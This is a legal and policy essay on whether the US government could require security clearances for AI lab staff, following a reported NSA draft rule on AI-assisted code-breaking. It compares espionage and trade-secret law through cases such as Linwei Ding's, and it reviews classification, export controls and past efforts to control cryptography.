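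Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had drafted rules that would require people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work to get a US government clearance (published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The rules would also give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result reached with AI, and make it harder for commercial users to use AI models to break encryption. The NSA had already shown the proposals to the companies.

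Reuters' account relies on two unnamed people, and the NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its questions. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly well supported, because other news organisations had already reported them. The pause at Google was new in the Reuters story. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November, but VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had complied. The Reuters story is the only source for the clearance requirement.

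Reuters could not find out whether the NSA means the proposals to become formal government requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. It also could not find out how the NSA would enforce a rule on clearances. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography. A binding rule would need a legal basis, such as export controls or classification, and without one the NSA would be relying on the labs to agree.

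The companies have agreed to a lot so far. The pauses were requests, and no company is known to have refused. But the NSA made those requests a few months after the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a single letter. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. A company in that position might reasonably doubt that it can refuse a request. If the NSA asks for clearances, staff could end up applying for them before any law requires it.

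The NSA seems to want clearances for a different reason than the think tanks do. Most think tank proposals would vet the people who can copy or sabotage a model, while the draft rules, as reported, would cover people who may discover something the government wants to keep secret. That is closer to the ordinary purpose of a clearance, especially if the government classifies the discoveries. But an engineer who works on a model's weights and not on cryptography might need no clearance, and could still give a foreign state a model capable of finding the same weaknesses.

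Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the government's role on a podcast released the day Reuters published its story. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. His support is notable because OpenAI is one of the companies that paused. But he described encryption as something of a special case, and the remarks Reuters quoted did not mention clearances, so they are weak evidence that he supports clearing lab staff in general.

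Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese labs kept working on the same problems during the pause, it could have erased most of the American lead.

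A short lead could still be worth protecting, because each month the weaknesses stay secret gives others time to move to stronger encryption. Google and Mozilla have sped up their own move since the December 2 announcement, and the discoveries do not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Soghoian's objection is stronger against a permanent requirement than a brief one, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the clearances would be temporary. They would also take time to grant, as DCSA already has a backlog, and uncleared researchers would presumably have to stay off the work in the meantime.

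The rules would hurt foreign cryptographers most. Reuters' other source said that some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. US labs employ experts from all over the world, and the labs would have to seek exemptions or keep the most important research for American staff. The limited access authorization would probably not help foreign cryptographers much, because it excludes Top Secret and intelligence information, and the government might well treat a new way of breaking widely used encryption as one or the other.

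## What does a clearance mean when nothing is classified?

Suppose an agency found a way to clear an engineer who handles the weights of a commercial model and does no code-breaking research. She would go on doing the same work with the same weights, and her legal position would hardly change.

### Four functions of a clearance

A clearance normally does four things. It is evidence that the government has vetted a person and judged her trustworthy. It permits her to see protected information that she needs for her work. It imposes a personal duty of secrecy, backed by penalties. Other people who hold classified information also rely on clearances to know whom they may share it with, because they may not pass it to anyone uncleared.

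A clearance investigation's findings are as true at a lab where nothing is classified as at a submarine yard. A false identity or a hidden link to a foreign intelligence service matters equally at both.

A clearance would not determine who can use the model weights, because the lab owns them and decides who gets access. The lab could give access to someone who had failed the government's checks and refuse it to someone who had passed.

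The duty of secrecy would also require nothing of an engineer who never receives classified information, because the government's standard non-disclosure agreement covers only that information. The agreement is otherwise strict. It lasts for life unless the government releases the signer, and it entitles the government to any money she makes from a disclosure. The engineer's duty to protect the weights comes from her employment contract and trade-secret law, and she already had that duty before she was vetted.

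Someone who holds a classified document must confirm that the recipient is authorised to have it before sharing it. No such general rule stops a lab's chief executive from showing the model's weights to an uncleared investor. The company could even post them online for anyone to download, as developers of open-weight models do.

A lab can imitate the three missing functions with its own access rules, confidentiality agreements and limits on sharing. Many of the measures in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard do this. But unlike a contractor bound by government rules, a lab can waive the rules it must follow, for instance when a product launch is late, because it wrote them itself.

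A vetting result does not bind an employer by itself. If DCSA tells a defence contractor that an engineer is ineligible, the contractor must keep her away from classified information, whatever it thinks of her. If DCSA told a frontier lab the same thing about someone who works on the weights of a commercial model, the lab could leave that person in the same job unless a statute, a contract or some other binding rule required it to act.

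### One theft under two sets of laws

The difference is easiest to see after a theft. Suppose the engineer copies the weights onto a drive and sells them to a foreign technology company. In one case, the lab trained the model under a classified contract and the weights are marked Secret, while in the other they are the lab's commercial property. The table lists the main laws that could apply. The first four are in the espionage chapter of the federal criminal code, and the next two come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made stealing trade secrets a federal crime.

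| Law | What someone must prove | Maximum penalty per count |
|---|---|---|
| Section 793(d) and (e) | She wilfully gave national-defence information to someone not entitled to it, or wilfully kept it | 10 years |
| Section 793(f) | Her gross negligence let such information go astray, or she knew of a loss and did not report it | 10 years |
| Section 794 | She gave it to a foreign government, or to its agent or citizen, with intent or reason to believe it would harm the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
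| Section 798 | She knowingly disclosed classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
| Section 1831, economic espionage | She knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |
| Section 1832, theft of trade secrets | She took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
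| Contract and civil trade-secret law | She broke her agreement or misused the secret; the lab must sue | Damages and court orders |

The penalties are fairly similar, except under section 794, where they are much heavier. Section 793 has the same ten-year maximum as ordinary trade-secret theft, and the maximum for economic espionage is higher. The proof required differs much more than the penalties do.

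If the weights are classified, the buyer's identity matters little under section 793. Prosecutors must show that the buyer was not entitled to the information, and they may have to show that the engineer had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They need not link the buyer to a foreign government or show that the weights had commercial value. If police arrested the engineer before the sale, she could still be convicted for wilfully keeping the drive at home.

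If the weights are company property, prosecutors must first prove that they are a trade secret. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2021), the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not know it. The engineer's lawyers could therefore challenge the lab's security, asking how many of her colleagues were able to copy the same file and whether anyone would have noticed. A frontier lab could probably meet this test, since reasonable measures need not be good enough to stop a foreign state, but it would have to discuss its security in court.

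To convict her of economic espionage, prosecutors must then show whom she meant to help. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the two offences differ in that ordinary theft concerns harm to the secret's owner, while economic espionage concerns a benefit to a foreign power. A private buyer counts as a foreign "instrumentality" only if a government substantially owns, controls or dominates it. That can be very hard to prove for a foreign start-up, even one that hopes to sell to the state.

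Prosecutors might also try to use section 793 of the Espionage Act for commercial weights. The Act dates from 1917, before the modern classification system, and section 793 covers information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is classified. A model that can find weaknesses in military software might seem to qualify. But courts have generally read the Act to protect information that the government itself keeps closely held, and a product that a company built with private money and rents to the public does not fit that description well. Such a prosecution would be novel, and a lab should not rely on it to protect its weights.

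Section 798 covers only certain kinds of classified information, mainly codes and communications intelligence, although the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter lists it as "Disclosure of classified information". It would not apply to a general-purpose model's weights merely because they were marked Secret. It could well apply to a classified method of breaking encryption, so it suits the NSA's plan better than it suits the think tanks' proposals.

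### When the engineer is only careless

Now suppose that she sells nothing, and uploads the weights to a public website by mistake.

If the lost weights are classified, the lab must report the loss, and the government can suspend the responsible employee's clearance, which ends her access. According to a summary of the *Espionage Act*, part of section 793 punishes losing material through gross negligence or failing to report a loss. Prosecutors could charge her under it, but they hardly ever bring such a case against someone who was merely negligent. An unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the weights, so cleared staff elsewhere still may not share them, but none of these measures can retrieve a copy that a foreign state has already downloaded.

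If the weights are company property, an honest mistake is not a crime under the Economic Espionage Act, which punishes people who act knowingly. Without a violation of the Act, the Attorney General can't ask a court to step in under it either. The response is left to the lab, which can discipline or sue the engineer, ask the website to take the file down, and seek an order against anyone who uses the weights knowing that they got out by accident. But the weights are no longer a secret once they are widely known, and no engineer could pay damages close to the lab's loss.

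The lab might also be careless, by letting too many people copy the weights or ignoring a warning about one of those people. Unless export controls or a government contract applied, no federal agency could order it to stop on the ground that the weights were secret. Trade-secret law does penalise a careless owner, but by weakening its claim against anyone who later steals the weights. From the government's point of view this penalty is rather perverse, because a foreign state gains just as much from the theft whether the lab's claim is strong or weak.

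### The Linwei Ding case

Prosecutors have tested the company-property version in court. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 as a software engineer to work on its supercomputing data centres. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that from the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he moved 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that, while still at Google, he founded a start-up in China and told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing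 products.

Prosecutors sorted the documents into seven categories of trade secret and charged Ding twice for each, once with theft and once with economic espionage. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and the jury had to mark on its verdict which ones qualified (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

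The espionage convictions lasted seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier read the statute fairly broadly, ruling that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove that when Ding committed the crime, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. They had based their theft case on the uploads, which ended in April 2023, while their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from September 2023 onward. The timing of his December download of the files to his own laptop matched that evidence better, but Chhabria told prosecutors that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

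On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

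On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing his conviction. The State Department also imposed sanctions that month on his start-up and four other Chinese companies.

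If Google's documents had been classified, prosecutors would not have needed to prove what Ding thought about the Chinese government in April 2023. Wilfully keeping them in a private cloud account could have been a crime by itself. The case is therefore good evidence that espionage is harder to prove when the documents belong to a company. It is weaker evidence that trade-secret law fails, because the jury found seven thefts and the judge upheld all of them.

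Trade-secret law can also be more severe than Ding's sentence suggests. Peter Williams ran a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops cyber-exploits, or tools for breaking into computers. He sold at least eight components to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. The components were meant only for the US government and select allies, yet the charges were two counts of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department. He got 87 months, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department announced that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, got 46 months for one count of the same offence. Sentences seem to depend heavily on what a thief took and what he did with it. The Wire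 China points out that prosecutors at Ding's trial offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove economic espionage too. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* describes the case of Walter Liew, who sold a method for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies. Prosecutors still struggled to hold the buyers to account, despite their obvious link to the state. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against one of them, the Pangang Group, after 15 years (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

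Vetting probably would not have stopped Ding. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that he began stealing three years after he joined, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. A check at hiring would have found no theft or job offer. A rule requiring him to report foreign business interests might have caught him later, if he had obeyed it. He could not have received a full clearance because he was not a US citizen.

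### Government jobs that are sensitive but not classified

The closest thing to a counter-example is that the federal government already vets some people for national security reasons even though they see nothing classified, and it can remove those who fail. Under a 1953 executive order, the head of an agency must designate a job as "sensitive" if the person in it could do material harm to national security. Many of these jobs require a clearance, but some do not. The courts have given agencies wide freedom to decide who may hold sensitive jobs, as two cases show.

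*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) was about Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that refitted Trident submarines, whose job required a clearance. The Navy refused him one because of a drinking problem and past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed proper procedure, but not whether refusing the clearance was the right decision.

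The Court gave two main reasons. First, the President's power to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution, chiefly from his role as commander-in-chief. Second, a clearance is a prediction about what a person might do, and outsiders are badly placed to second-guess it. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and if Congress wanted the board to review clearance decisions, the Court would expect it to say so specifically.

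*Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013) extended this to people without access to classified information. Rhonda Conyers was an accounting technician at the Defense Department's finance service, and Devon Northover worked for the agency that runs grocery stores on military bases. Both held sensitive jobs that required no clearance. After the department found them ineligible for those jobs, it suspended Conyers indefinitely and demoted Northover. The Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the board, ruled seven to three that *Egan* also barred the board from reviewing these findings.

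The majority thought the risk mattered more than the classification. Judges who sided with the government suggested that even a base shop's stock of sunglasses or rehydration drinks might reveal where a unit was about to deploy. The dissenters replied that Congress had given federal employees a right to appeal, that *Egan* was a narrow exception concerning classified information, and that a very large number of employees could lose that right under the majority's reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014.

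There are good reasons to think that the *Conyers* reasoning would not carry over to a frontier lab. It seems to fit very well at first, because if a grocery worker's view of the sunglasses can be sensitive, so can an engineer's access to the weights.

Above all, the government was the employer. The Defense Department could act on its finding because it controlled Conyers's job, much as a lab controls its engineers' jobs. The "sensitive" label affected her because her employer had to follow a rule that only eligible people could hold such posts. The label did not let her see classified information or impose the duty of secrecy that comes with it. *Conyers* therefore fits the account of the four functions quite well, because the evidence about her remained and an employer's rule gave it consequences.

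Both cases also concerned who may review a decision and did not address whether the government may require vetting. Their limits on appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board would not affect a private engineer, who has no such appeal and would have to sue in an ordinary court under contract, discrimination or state employment law. *Egan* also rests on presidential control of the government's own information, which does not include commercial weights.

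Courts have sometimes applied *Egan* to private companies, but in cases where the company was doing the government's work. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), an appeals court refused to review Boeing's decision to deny an employee unescorted access to the Air Force One programme, because the Air Force had delegated that authority to the company. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), another appeals court let an engineer of Iranian descent argue that his employer did not really require the clearance he had failed to get, since it had kept other engineers who lacked one. Under *Zeinali*, a lab that demanded clearances from staff who handled nothing classified would have to explain why the job needed one, and it might struggle to if some colleagues were doing the same work without one.

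### Is the result useful as information alone?

Supporters of vetting can reasonably reply that, even without a statute, a lab wants to know whether an applicant is working for a foreign intelligence service. RAND's name check relies on this idea. The reply seems right for the clearest cases, since few security chiefs would leave a person in charge of model weights after learning that the government had matched him to a foreign spy.

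This argument is less convincing for doubtful cases, which are probably more common. An agency might report an unexplained foreign contact involving one of a lab's best researchers a month before a major release. The lab would lose a lot by moving the researcher and perhaps gain nothing, while other people would bear much of the harm if the suspicion were correct. A lab that badly needs someone can also interpret a vague finding generously. Information alone therefore helps most where the lab's interests already match the country's.

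Others besides the lab would rely on the result. Other labs might ask applicants whether they had passed, and customers, investors or a government department might treat a vetted workforce as a sign that a company was secure. They would know less than the lab about what the agency had checked, and might rely on the result more.

Anyone harmed by the agency's mistake probably couldn't recover much from the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims for libel and misrepresentation, which would hinder both an engineer the agency wrongly flagged and a lab it wrongly reassured. The Privacy Act allows some suits over inaccurate records, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents, allows damages only for intentional or wilful conduct, and lets agencies exempt many investigative files. The lab would be easier to sue. If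 it acted on a false warning, the engineer might sue, and if it ignored a true one, anyone harmed by a resulting theft could cite the warning as proof that the lab had known of the risk.

In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 engineers, two of whom secretly work for a foreign state. Its vetting check catches half of such agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The check would flag about 11 people, ten of them innocent, and pass the other 989, including one agent. The chance that an engineer is an agent would be 1 in 500 before the check and about 1 in 990 after a pass. That is a real improvement, but the lab could easily lose it by relaxing its other controls, for example by letting engineers who pass copy the model weights without anyone else present.

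The Williams case shows how this can happen to an experienced company. Before joining the firms that became the L3Harris unit, Williams worked for several years at Australia's signals intelligence agency, which presumably vetted him closely. Uren (2025) recounts in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that when the company began to suspect a leak, Williams, who was himself the leaker, led the investigation and fired a researcher, who later said he had been a scapegoat. No public evidence shows that anyone trusted Williams because of a particular clearance, but his career looked like a strong reference.

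A label such as "cleared" can also be wrong because the investigation behind it was never completed. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private contractor for federal background investigations, of submitting at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete. The company later gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle. The agencies that received those files had no easy way to tell which investigations were thorough, and a lab that received only the word "cleared" would find it even harder. It would be safer for the agency to state what it had checked and when, so that the lab did not mistake a two-year-old search of terrorism records for a judgement that an engineer could be trusted with unsupervised access to the model weights.

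## Could the government make vetting compulsory?

Under existing law, the government could make vetting compulsory for some lab staff, but probably not for most. It can require vetting for people who work on its own contracts and use export controls to make labs vet foreign employees. It would almost certainly need a new statute to require vetting for an American engineer who handles the weights of a commercial model.

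The First Amendment strongly protects research and publication, but courts seem less likely to treat a file of model weights as speech. A rule about who may handle weights would therefore be easier to defend than the NSA's draft rule, which is about who may do research on breaking encryption.

### Classifying a lab's own work

The most direct method would be to classify the weights, because everyone who used them would then need a clearance. The Information Security Oversight Office's text of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be produced by or for the government, or the government must own or control it. It must belong to a listed category. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

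A new way to break encryption would easily fit the list of categories, which includes cryptology. Model weights might fit under scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The obstacle is that a lab owns a model it trains with its own money and staff, and the order's definition of "information" covers only what the government owns or controls, or what was produced for it.

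The order does not define "control", so an agency might try to interpret it broadly. If a lab lends the NSA a copy of an unreleased model for testing, the agency controls that copy and could probably classify what its testers write about it. The agency would have a much harder time arguing that it also controls the original on the lab's servers. President Carter's 1978 order, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research that used no classified information until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order has no such provision, which leaves a little more room for argument, but the ownership condition should usually lead to the same result.

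Some lab work could still qualify for classification. If an agency pays a lab to look for weaknesses in a cipher, for example, the lab produces the findings for the government. Anything an employee writes from classified material is also classified. This may soon matter more. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the government will use classified benchmarks under the June 2 executive order to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". An employee would need a clearance to see those benchmarks, and her report on how a model performed might be classified. Testing a model would not by itself make its weights classified.

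Another provision covers contractors, licensees and grantees who come up with something they believe needs classifying. They must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A lab with a Pentagon contract is a contractor, so the NSA might argue that the provision covers a code-breaking discovery made there. But holding a contract for one purpose does not turn a lab's independent discoveries into government information. A similar provision in Carter's order was little used at first. After nearly two years, the office that oversees classification told the House Committee on Government Operations that it had taken no action under it.

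A president could remove the ownership condition without asking Congress. Officials could then mark more information "Secret", but this would have little effect on a private company with no government business, because the order's sanctions apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The sanctions are also mostly workplace penalties, such as suspension or loss of access.

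### The nuclear exception

In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress made one kind of information secret no matter who creates it. This information, called Restricted Data, is all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret even if no official has marked it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work, as Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?*.

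The two Princeton researchers think the Act could apply to AI. A model that explained how to build a bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. Weights that anyone could download might themselves be born secret if people could extract such information from them. With a closed model, the lab can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

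No court has tested this theory, but it is the only existing way a private model could become secret without the government having any stake in it. It would be a poor basis for vetting lab staff in general. The secrecy would depend on what information about nuclear weapons a model contained, which has little to do with whether a foreign state would want to steal the model. A lab might also avoid the problem by removing that information from the training data. And for someone with no government contract or licence, the Act mainly punishes disclosure, and only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. It doesn't require private employers to investigate their staff.

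The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate it. The government used this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together, and a district judge issued a preliminary injunction. Then a newspaper printed much the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

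*The Progressive* is weak support for restraining AI research. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, the government relied on a statute that specifically covered the information, and nobody doubted the weapon's power. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that no statute gave the government power to block publication and that the executive had no inherent power to do so (MTSU's *classified documents*).

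Alex Mark and Aaron Scher draw on both cases in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the fullest recent study of whether the government could classify AI research. They argue that enforcing such a scheme would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume these bans unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case.

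Mark and Scher doubted that speculative risks from AI would pass this test, and wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The encryption discoveries of 2026 strengthen the government's case, since a working attack on a cipher that banks use would be a concrete danger. But the government might struggle to prove that the danger is immediate. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement that their discoveries posed no immediate threat, and the White House promoted that statement on social media, as VandeHei reports.

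### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

When the government tried to restrain private cryptographers in the 1970s, its main legal tool was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the Act, if the head of a defence agency concludes that disclosing an invention in a patent application would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep it secret. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that this standard is looser than the one for classifying documents, and that no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors can claim compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested.

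In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, when it would end or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle order in October.

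Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. Middle managers had requested it. Inman had personally approved the Seattle order after the agency's reviewers disagreed, reasoning that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. (The current classification order requires the opposite: if there is significant doubt, officials must not classify.)

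The protests helped Davida more than the law did. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) explains that the applicants never used the formal procedure for challenging the order, and that contacts by the university's administrators apparently got it lifted. This left the Act's constitutionality unsettled.

The Act would be of little use for vetting lab staff. It applies only after someone files for a patent, and a lab that finds a way to break encryption can keep it as a trade secret. Inman said that Davida would never have received an order if he had published in a journal instead. A secrecy order also requires an inventor to keep the invention secret, but involves no check on whether the inventor, or anyone else who knows about it, can be trusted.

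In 1978 Inman told the journal *Science* that the government could classify private research only under the patent and export laws. He wanted something like the authority the Atomic Energy Act gives the government over nuclear data. The House committee found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, but it warned that regulations or agreements might give them that status if Congress did not act.

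The first step was a voluntary agreement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. Members agreed to assume, without seeing any evidence, that some published cryptography could endanger national security. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider limits on publication, and by October they had drafted a plan under which authors would voluntarily send sensitive papers to the NSA before publishing. If the agency objected, five advisers with clearances would recommend whether the government should try to block publication. The President's science adviser would appoint three of them and the NSA would appoint two. The group endorsed voluntary review in 1981, over Davida's dissent.

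This resembles the arrangement in 2026, when the NSA again asked and the researchers mostly agreed. But the academics could continue their research and submit only finished papers, whereas the labs have paused the research itself. The 1980 plan also required clearances only for the advisers. Nobody proposed to vet the cryptographers, although many of them worked on subjects that greatly worried the NSA.

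Export controls lasted longer. In the early 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. He sued in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, and a district court ruled for him in 1996. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, could be protected speech, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

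Mark and Scher apply *Bernstein* separately to an AI model's training algorithms and its weights. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms because people write, read and discuss them, though the protection may be weaker in a company than in a university. Weights are probably not protected, because they are mostly unreadable to people and serve as instructions to a machine. Courts have often upheld controls on code because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a court let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. Such rulings support the case for restricting access to weights, but no court has yet ruled on whether weights are speech.

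### Tools that apply to companies

The deemed-export rule comes closest to compulsory vetting for lab staff, because a lab may need a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Officials can approve the licence on condition that the lab follows a technology control plan. The department's guidance lists personnel screening as one of the things it expects in these plans. A lab could refuse to vet the employee, but it would have to keep them off the controlled work.

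Under some exceptions, companies can release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If a model's output counts as military technical data, separate arms-export rules apply, and the government's policy under those rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. They may therefore be excluded from some work without any real individual assessment.

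The rule does not cover American citizens or permanent residents, so it cannot support a general vetting requirement. It also gives officials a lot of discretion. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign scientists from a computer technology conference in California, and it backed down only partly after the State Department objected. The digital-rights group EFF has called the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models an escalation of unconstitutional retaliation against the company. A court ruling to that effect would count against those controls but would not stop the department from applying a general rule to every lab for ordinary security reasons.

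The government has more freedom when it is the customer or the landlord. It can make vetting a condition of a contract, a grant, or the use of a federal computing site, and the condition can cover Americans as well as foreigners. For example, a lab that wanted to train a model at a data centre on Energy Department land might have to accept background investigations for everyone who worked there. The agency would not need a new statute if it already had the power to make the agreement. But the lab could refuse and build its data centre somewhere else.

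Such conditions also have legal limits. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. A condition limited to staff on a government project would probably be safe, but one that also covered the lab's other cryptographers could be challenged. Researchers saw early that funding could bring government control. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation, which offered to fund only the part of his proposal that did not interest the NSA. Inman phoned to say that the NSA wanted to fund the rest. Adleman refused because he worried about what would happen if the agency then wanted to classify the work.

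The Defense Production Act would be of limited use for making vetting compulsory. It lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, ban the hoarding of scarce materials and compel companies to provide information. Mark and Scher argue that it is a poor basis for restricting models or research because Congress meant it to secure supplies for national defence. The power to collect information might let the government ask how a lab vets its staff, but that is not a power to require a particular check.

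A more aggressive administration could place a priority order for a classified version of a model, which might give the lab a classified contract it could not easily refuse. Staff who worked on the contract would need clearances, but colleagues who had trained the commercial version would not.

### What a new statute would need

Congress could require vetting for anyone who handles the weights of the most capable models, whether or not the lab has a government contract. It already requires checks on private workers in some other industries. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand clear authority from Congress if an agency tries to license models or classify research. They base this on the major questions doctrine, which applies when an agency claims power over something of great economic or political importance. A vetting rule for certain staff at a few companies would be much more modest,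 so a court might not apply the doctrine to it. The agency would still need a statute giving it power over those people.

Procedural requirements could cause more delay than the constitutional questions. A significant new regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days open for public comment, then up to 90 more days in review. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also needs approval to put identical questions to ten or more people, as a vetting questionnaire would. Congress could waive these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend for AI rules. Courts also sometimes let agencies skip public comment, as one did in 2004 for a rule that barred people whom aviation agencies considered security risks from holding pilots' licences.

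A court might not apply the First Amendment to a statute that covered only access to weights, if it saw weights as only machine instructions. Even if it did, a rule that applied regardless of what anyone was saying would face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to be substantially related to an important government interest. Stopping foreign states from stealing frontier models would very likely count as important. The lab's lawyers might do better arguing that the vetting was unfair or too intrusive than making a First Amendment claim.

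A court would be more likely to strike down a statute about research topics. Because the statute would single out a subject, the court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule no broader than necessary. The government's best precedent might be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that they were about to attack. But that ban covered help given to those groups, and people could still speak on their own. A rule that kept a cryptographer from discussing mathematics with colleagues at an American company would restrict speech much further.

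In 1979, Inman suggested that any restriction on private cryptography should cover only a central core of critical information, and that the government should have to justify it before a judge, perhaps in a special court that could handle secrets. He also wanted the government to promptly compensate anyone who lost money because of the restriction. A vetting statute with these sensible limits would have a better chance of surviving in court, and the labs might find it easier to accept.

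### Which tools could support the NSA's draft rule?

The table shows how far each tool could support a clearance requirement for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies.

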